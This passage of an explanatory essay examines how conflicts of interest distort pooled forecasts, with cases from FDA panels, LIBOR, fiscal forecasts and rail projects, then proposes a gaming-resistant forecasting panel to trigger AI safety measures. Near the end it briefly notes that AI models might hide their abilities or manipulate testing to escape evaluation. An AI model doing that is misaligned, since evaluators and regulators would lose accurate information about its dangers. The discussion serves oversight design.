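None of these comparisons proves that money changed anyone's mind. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members with several ties may have voted like members with none because they depended less on any one company, or because they may have been more expert or more sceptical to begin with.

It is similarly unclear whether exclusive ties influence votes. A company would naturally invite a doctor who already admires its drug to join its advisory board. His admiration would then explain both the tie and the vote, and he would vote the same way without the tie. A stronger test would compare the same members' votes before and after they gained or lost a tie.

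A committee could safely admit people with several ties if having those ties makes them independent. But if independent people are just more likely to have several ties, a biased doctor could take money from a second company to look trustworthy, which Pham-Kanter fears some might do.

Payments can also bias a panel's information without changing what anyone believes. Members of the public may speak at FDA meetings, and *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of earlier research, reports that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Drug companies often pay for patients' travel and have an incentive to choose patients whom the drug has helped. Each patient may be telling the truth, but the committee hears from too few patients whom the drug did not help. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026)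 point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has also given less attention to its committees' patient and consumer representatives, some of whom come from groups that drug companies fund.

Some economists doubt that members of FDA advisory committees have much to gain. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, examined 24 committee meetings in 2006 and found that the meetings had little or no effect on the share prices of the companies involved. A member who owned shares would therefore have earned little by swaying the vote. But share prices react only to surprises, so an important result may not move them if investors expected it. A consultant who hopes for more work from a company may also care more about pleasing it than about its share price.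 The meetings about particular drugs involved only 12 companies, and the FDA supported Vernon's work.

### What exclusion costs

The people with ties are often the ones who know most, so excluding them all can deprive a panel of expertise. FDA staff and former committee members told GAO that the experts the FDA wanted were the same ones industry sought for its research. Lurie and colleagues mention that a meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

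Suppose half of all new drugs deserve approval. A specialist with a conflict of interest supports 95% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones, while a generalist without one supports 75% of the good and 25% of the bad. The specialist is biased towards approval but is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the generalist. The generalist is the better adviser only if approving a bad drug does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

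A 2007 law capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant to advisory committee members. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* finds that members' average expertise then fell sharply. It finds little evidence that members had voted for their financial interests, and stronger evidence that their expertise and links to advocacy groups shaped their votes. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

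Critics reply that the FDA could easily find qualified experts without conflicts. Several public interest groups reached this conclusion after reanalysing a study that the agency had commissioned, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied had conflict rates of 20% or less. The FDA has sometimes let conflicted members attend without voting, which lets the committee draw on their knowledge but also lets them persuade the voting members.

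### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. He said the dismissals were necessary to free the committee from industry influence. He had earlier told the Senate that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest.

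Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, trace that figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Across the 99 voting meetings they checked, the average share of members reporting a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. From 2016 on, it was 6.2%, or less than one person per meeting. Most of those conflicts were research grants. Consulting fees, shares and royalties each affected less than 1% of members.

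These figures are based on members' own reports. They may also overstate the problem, because the published records include past ties and some ties the government did not consider conflicts. Under the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a conflict may not discuss or vote on the product concerned, and may not vote on the maker's other products or on directly competing vaccines. Lurie had criticised conflicts on FDA committees for two decades, so he had no obvious reason to play them down here.

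Kennedy then chose new members himself. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory panels to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of them from serving and set aside the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. The government appealed only against the ruling on appointments. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that the government's lawyer told an appeals court in October that the order was preventing the committee from meeting. Some of the appeal judges questioned whether Murphy had properly justified the order. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the March ruling.

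Whatever the courts decide, the case shows a gap in rules that cover only members' finances. A member with a financial conflict controls only one of the 17 votes, but whoever appoints the panel can influence all of them. The appointer may choose people for their known views, even if they have no financial ties and report what they believe. Taking the median of the members' judgments or paying them for accuracy would not correct this, because nobody is misreporting.

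### How banks moved LIBOR

The London interbank offered rate, or LIBOR, was until recently a pooled forecast that set the interest on roughly $300 trillion of loans and other contracts. It was meant to measure how much large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every morning, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. For many years the US dollar panel had 16 banks, and the organiser discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. The banks often had no recent loans to support their answers, and nobody paid them for accuracy.

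Many of the banks whose submissions determined LIBOR had large stakes in the result. A bank that owed LIBOR on more contracts than it was owed would gain if the rate fell. In 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to settle investigations in Britain and the United States. The British regulator found that between 2005 and 2009 its traders had made at least 257 requests to influence the bank's submissions for LIBOR or the equivalent euro rate. Other banks later paid larger penalties.

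To see why trimming did not stop them, suppose 16 banks honestly believe they could borrow at 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%. The bank at 5.09% owes LIBOR on $10 billion for the next three months.

| What the banks submit | LIBOR | What the bank saves |
|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 5.0750% | nothing |
| The bank says 5.03% instead of 5.09% | 5.0675% | $187,500 |
| The bank says 4.50% instead | 5.0675% | $187,500 |
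| The bank and the two just above it all say 5.00% | 5.0450% | $750,000 |

Trimming makes the absurd answer of 4.50% no more useful to a bank trying to lower the rate than the plausible answer of 5.03%. But even a discarded false answer lowers the average, because it pushes an honest low answer into the middle group and an honest higher one out of it. The plausible false answer also has more effect with trimming than without it. A plain average of all 16 answers would have fallen by only half as much, because each answer would count for one sixteenth instead of one eighth. Three banks acting together move the rate four times as far as one.

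A median would not have helped, because in this example the same lie would have lowered it from 5.075% to 5.065%. The median makes honesty the best strategy for people who each want the result to be a particular number, but this bank wants the rate to be as low as possible.

During the financial crisis, the banks also shared a stake in giving low answers. The organiser published each bank's answer, and a high answer suggested that other banks thought the bank might fail. Barclays lowered its answers to avoid bad publicity. If every bank lowers its answer by the same amount, the average falls by that amount, however many answers the organiser discards.

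The traders' written requests are much better evidence of motive than a correlation between ties and votes. There is also statistical evidence consistent with the requests. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2019) found that banks' submissions were related to how much they stood to gain, and that this relationship disappeared after the investigations began.

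It is harder to say which answers were false, because a bank could often defend several. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former trader, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a submission influenced by a bank's trading position could not be its honest opinion. A trader can bias a pooled forecast by asking for the lowest defensible answer, without any single answer looking dishonest.

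Regulators eventually stopped relying on banks' estimates of their borrowing rates. The dollar Libor panel made its last submissions in June 2023, and most contracts now use a rate calculated from overnight loans. Someone who wants to manipulate that rate has to lend or borrow real money on bad terms, rather than just submit a false estimate.

### Governments that forecast their way under a limit

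A finance ministry that forecasts strong growth can promise more spending without announcing higher taxes. Fiscal rules can strengthen the temptation to forecast optimistically. Eurozone governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, and the only deficit figure available for next year's budget is a forecast.

Suppose a country's income is €1,000 billion, taxes raise 40% of income, and the government plans to spend €435 billion next year. If it expects growth of 1%, it must forecast a deficit of 3.1% and find savings. If it forecasts growth of 2%, the forecast deficit is 2.6% and the budget complies.

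*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Jeffrey Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes.

| Forecast made | Growth too high by | Budget balance too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.4 points | 0.2% of national income |
| Two years ahead | 1.1 points | 0.8% |
| Three years ahead | 1.8 points | 1.5% |

The optimistic bias in official budget forecasts was greater in booms, and greater still in countries subject to the eurozone's fiscal rules. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that governments were most optimistic when their deficits were already above 3% of GDP, and regularly predicted rapid improvements that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body provided budget forecasts.

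Official forecasts are most skewed where a deficit limit applies, which is what one would expect if governments were gaming the limit, but this is still a correlation. A government whose deficit has just passed 3% may sincerely expect a better year to follow a bad one. Countries that create independent forecasters may already have had more careful finance ministries. The figures also include the 2008 financial crisis, which made many honest forecasts badly wrong. Comparing official forecasts with private ones made on the same day would control for much of that bad luck.

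### Chile's panels

Frankel's main exception is Chile. Since 2001 its government has tried to base spending on what it would earn in a normal year, so that it saves during booms and can borrow in recessions. This requires estimates of the economy's normal output and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. A minister who wanted to spend more could raise either estimate.

Chile asks two panels of outside experts for forecasts. Each member of the copper panel forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the government discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Members of the other panel forecast investment, the workforce and productivity, and officials use these forecasts to calculate normal output. The copper average is calculated much like LIBOR, but the banks that helped set LIBOR owed billions of dollars at that rate, and the experts have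 no such debts tied to their forecasts.

The copper panel's estimate for the 2007 budget was $1.21 a pound. Copper sold for more than $3 that year, and the government saved most of the difference, running a surplus of almost 8% of national income. It could then afford a large stimulus when the world economy shrank in 2009. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts had not been too optimistic, even in booms.

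The panels' estimates were not especially accurate, however. Copper averaged about $3 a pound over the following ten years, so the copper panel's estimate was less than half the right figure. Chile benefited because the error encouraged saving. Later errors were overestimates. In 2013 the other panel's work implied normal growth of almost 5% a year, but the economy grew by only about 2% a year over the next six years. Choosing panelists without a stake removes a reason to exaggerate, but they can still all make the same mistake.

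The panels also protect only two of the numbers that go into the budget. The finance ministry forecasts tax revenue itself, and its 2024 forecast was far too high. The deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy and the copper price, was more than 3% of national income, compared with a target of about 2%. The ministry has traditionally chosen which experts to invite, so the system depends on its willingness to pick independent ones. Because a government that sets up such panels probably already wants to save, one country's record is not enough to tell how much of the restraint the panels caused.

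### Trains that run half empty

A high forecast of passenger numbers can win railway planners the money to build. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and on average passenger numbers were about half of what planners had predicted. Road forecasts were also often badly wrong, but they were not too high on average.

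Selection could produce some of the rail error even if planners are honest. Suppose three proposed lines would each carry 10 million passengers a year, and honest planners forecast 7 million, 10 million and 13 million. If the government builds only the line with the highest forecast, ridership will fall 23% short of that forecast, although the three forecasts were right on average. Anyone who studies only completed projects will therefore find that the forecasts were too optimistic.

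Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Governments also choose among roads, and road forecasts contain large errors, yet roads did not fall short of their forecasts on average. The difference may come from how much depends on the forecast. Bain (2009), in *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts*, found that traffic on about 100 toll roads averaged 23% less than predicted. Companies often compete for the right to build a toll road, and the bidder that predicts the most traffic can offer the government the best terms. The shortfall is consistent with deliberate exaggeration, but the company with the most optimistic honest forecast would also tend to win.

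The British government asks planners to correct for optimism by adding a standard percentage to their cost estimates, based on how far similar past projects overran. The adjustment works whether the optimism is sincere or strategic, as long as planners don't respond by lowering their first estimates.

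## How could forecasts trigger AI safety measures without being gamed?

Some AI developers have promised to add safeguards or hold a model back once their models become capable enough to be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, it will install filters that block such help before deploying the model. The primer adds that the developer should delay deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that governments make the same kind of promise to one another.

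An if-then commitment can be triggered by something other than a forecast, such as a test result, the developer's own judgment, or an expectation about models that don't exist yet.

### Where forecasts already count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses all of these in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, so an expectation alone is enough.

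On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In a filing for its planned share sale, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

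The forecast did not trigger a pause. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development, test its models more thoroughly and publish reports that outsiders review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

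Anthropic's current policy still promises a delay, but only if the company has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second condition is another forecast, and anyone at the company who opposed a delay would only have to argue that a rival might soon catch up. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally make the final decisions about risk.

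The European Union relies more on measurement. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that pose "systemic risks", currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Developers who sign the code must define risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, but that each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

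The chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on pooled forecasts and surveys produced with other developers. These forecasts aid planning, but safeguards depend on the tier a model reaches rather than on the predicted date.

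Competitors also complicate the European rules. In July 2026, a taskforce of companies that had signed the code discussed clauses that would let a developer change its safety measures if competitors released unsafe models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### How far outsiders can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

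In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, which Zinner notes included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but without it readers cannot judge the forecasts behind the November announcement.

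The evaluators did reveal how close the decision was. Anthropic's public report in August said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

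In Anthropic's example, a measure of training scale grows by a factor of 9 in a year at the normal rate of progress, and by a factor of 81 at double that rate. At 1.97 times the normal rate, it would grow by a factor of about 76. A small disagreement about the normal rate could easily account for the difference between 76 and 81. As in the flood-barrier example, someone who wanted a particular answer would have needed to exaggerate only slightly.

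### Who would want to move the forecast

Suppose a government asks a panel to forecast dangerous AI capabilities and promises to delay new models if the forecast is high enough. Almost everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in the result.

| Who | What they might gain or lose | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and founders with shares | A delay could lower the value of their shares | Down |
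| Investors and computing suppliers | A delay could leave expensive computers underused | Down |
| Rival developers | A delay helps them if it applies only to a competitor | Up or down |
| Campaigners for a slowdown | A delay is what they want | Up |
| Campaigners against a slowdown | A delay is what they oppose | Down |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

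A person's incentive to distort a forecast can change direction depending on whom the trigger applies to. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. An executive who wants a slowdown but won't slow down alone might understate the danger if the trigger applied only to his company, but overstate it if the trigger applied to everyone.

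Anthropic may also have had conflicting motives for its announcement. A company that wanted to avoid obligations would have kept quiet about meeting its threshold. But the obligations were mild, and a company preparing to sell shares might be happy to tell investors that its research was speeding up. Neither motive shows that Anthropic skewed the forecast, but an outsider could not correct for any bias without knowing which motive was stronger.

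### Why these forecasts are hard to reward

The most obvious question for the panel, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, rewards forecasters for understating the risk if the catastrophe would leave nobody alive to collect the payment. Suppose a disinterested forecaster believes the chance is q and reports r. The quadratic score normally gives him an average penalty of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². The first term is the penalty if the catastrophe happens, weighted by its probability, and it doesn't matter to him if he is dead. Only (1 − q)r² is left, which is smallest when r is zero. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore earns $9 more on average, on the $1,000 scale, by reporting zero than by reporting 10%.

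A pause creates the opposite problem. If a forecast of danger leads the government to stop a project, nobody finds out what would have happened without the pause. Anyone who exaggerated the danger to get the pause therefore escapes the penalty, like the expert who lied about wind because he knew the company would choose solar.

Long horizons weaken every penalty. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in ten years is worth only $614 today, and by then the forecaster may have left the field. Shorter horizons help, but the danger is still hard to assess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

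The people with the best evidence mostly work for the developers, and surveying them may not be enough. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review also discussed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from a survey.

### Building a trigger that someone can score

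The simplest trigger would pause AI development when a panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within ten years reached 10%. It has every weakness just described, but it can be improved by changing one part at a time.

The panel forecasts how each model that developers expect to finish within six months will do on a test made up of research tasks. Each task would take a skilled researcher about a month, and a model passes if it completes half of them. An outside evaluator keeps the tasks secret. This applies Wang and Pfeiffer's idea of forecasting a proxy. The test measures what the model can do when training ends, so a later delay does not change the result.

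The test must be related to the danger, and choosing one takes judgment. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together professional forecasters and subject experts to identify policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A similar group could choose the tests, though people with a stake in the outcome would try to influence that choice too.

**The response should be gradual.** For example, the pooled forecast could set how long a new model must spend in outside testing before its developer can use it in its own research. A forecast of 20% or lower would require no wait, and each percentage point above 20% would add one day, up to 40 days. This applies Wüthrich and colleagues' results on gradual responses. Anthropic similarly suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

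**The panel should balance opposing interests.** Of its nine members, two would own shares in AI developers, two would campaign for a slowdown, and five would have no known stake. Evaluators with inside access, like METR's, could fill some of those five places. Different bodies should appoint each group so that no single official can determine the result by picking the members. Members would submit their forecasts secretly, and the organiser would take the median. The balance applies Krishna and Morgan's finding that advisers with opposite biases are more useful than advisers who share a bias, and the use of the median follows from Louis and colleagues' work on extreme reports.

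Members would also have to stop trading the developers' shares, because they could profit from knowing about a long delay in advance. This is a practical concern: Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

**The evaluator could test models at random.** The full test takes experts weeks, so the evaluator can run it on only one model in four. After the forecasts are in, it draws the models to test, giving each the same chance, and the panel is paid for its forecasts on those models. This adapts Chen and colleagues' example of a teaching assistant who grades one question. Because the odds don't depend on the forecasts, ordinary scores are enough to reward honesty. The promise to follow the draw is much easier to believe for tests than for pauses or exemptions, because an unnecessary test does little harm, while a random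 pause could stop a useful project and a random exemption could release a dangerous one.

To keep the same incentive, the organiser must multiply the payments for tested models by four. An average scale of $100,000 per forecast therefore requires a scale of $400,000 for each forecast on a tested model. With nine members and 20 models a year, this would cost at most $18 million a year on average, which is a lot for a small evaluator but very little compared with what developers spend on computers.

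**A test backs up the forecasts.** Every model also gets a short automated test as soon as training ends. If it scores above a level set in advance, the full 40-day wait applies whatever the panel has forecast, and the wait continues until the required safeguards are ready. This is Karnofsky's ordinary if-then commitment. The panel can trigger precautions before anyone has measured a danger, but it can't cancel the safeguards once the test has found one.

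### One forecaster who wants delay and one who wants none

Suppose the members' honest forecasts for a model are 22%, 26%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 34%, 36%, 40% and 45%. The two campaigners' honest forecasts are 30% and 34%, and the two shareholders' are 36% and 40%. The table shows the required wait if some of them give the most extreme answer they can.

| What they report | Wait under the average | Wait under the median |
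|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 12.6 days | 12 days |
| The first campaigner says 100% | 20.3 days | 14 days |
| The first shareholder says 0% | 8.6 days | 10 days |
| Both of them do this | 16.3 days | 12 days |
| Both campaigners say 100% | 27.7 days | 16 days |
| Both campaigners and both shareholders do this | 19.2 days | 8 days |

Under the median, one liar lengthens or shortens the wait by two days. When all four lie, their lies cancel out, and the result is the middle forecast of the five members without a stake. The wait then falls to eight days instead of returning to 12 because the panel loses everything the other four knew.

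The payments do not stop these lies. The campaigner can get the same two extra days by reporting 34% instead of 30%, at an average cost of $160. The shareholder can remove two days by reporting 30% instead of 36%, which costs him $360. If he owns $5 million in shares and each day of delay lowers their value by 0.01%, he saves $1,000. Secrecy makes it harder to know how much to misreport, but the median and the balance of the panel provide most of the protection. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would ignore the payments, but he would still have only one vote.

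The median protects less well against manipulation when honest opinion is divided. If four members believe 10%, four believe 70% and one believes 30%, the last member can set the wait anywhere from zero to 40 days. AI experts often disagree this much. The organiser could require a second panel when the middle forecasts are far apart, which would make it riskier for a manipulator to rely on one member.

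The backstop limits what a shareholder can gain from a low forecast, because the full wait still applies if the model scores highly on the automated test. Campaigners who want delay can gain more by lying, because a harmless model may then have to wait. The 40-day limit is the main protection against this, and a longer limit would make their votes more valuable.

Both sides could also try to change the test result. An employee on the panel might arrange for the evaluator to receive a weaker version of the model, which would make his low forecast look accurate. Evaluators need enough access to confirm that they are testing the strongest version, including any the developer has not released. Even that may not be enough if the model can hide its abilities. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The automated test and the full test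 could then both miss those abilities, and the panel would be paid for forecasting the wrong answer.

### The case for leaving forecasts out

A government could trigger safety measures using only measured conditions. Nobody can lower a model's count of computing operations by making a forecast, and if a published test triggers the measures, the developer can't blame a biased panel. Once a forecast can delay a product worth billions, people will also put more effort into distorting it, so the government may lose an honest warning it could have gotten by asking the same experts for unofficial advice.

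Cotra's main objection to current practice is that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. The objection applies to a panel's median too, which is still a judgment, however carefully the organiser collects it. Honest panels can also be badly wrong, as Chile's copper experts were. If a panel underestimated AI that badly, it would set waits that were too short.

Developers' failure to act on a trigger may be a bigger problem than a flawed trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears to deceive people. It argues that AI models have since met, or nearly met, all of them, and that companies should therefore pause. A more sophisticated condition will not help if developers can see it being met and carry on.

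The best reply is that measurement often comes too late. Zinner points out that by the time a test shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Strong security and monitoring can take a long time to build, so someone has to decide when to start without waiting for the test results.

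That decision will depend on a forecast even if the rules don't mention one. At present, the forecast comes from the developer, whose staff have a stake in it, and the public can't see most of the evidence. The panel would also be biased and often wrong, but its members would have different stakes, and its record would be public within months. Its forecasts seem better suited to starting preparations than to stopping a project, because a false alarm that starts preparations wastes only some money and a few weeks. For a long pause, a measured condition is harder to game than a forecast.

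Before relying on the panel, a government could run the test suggested earlier for company markets. Two similar panels would forecast the same models for a year, but only one panel's forecasts would affect the waits. With only 20 models a year, the comparison would probably reveal large distortions but miss a shift of two or three points.
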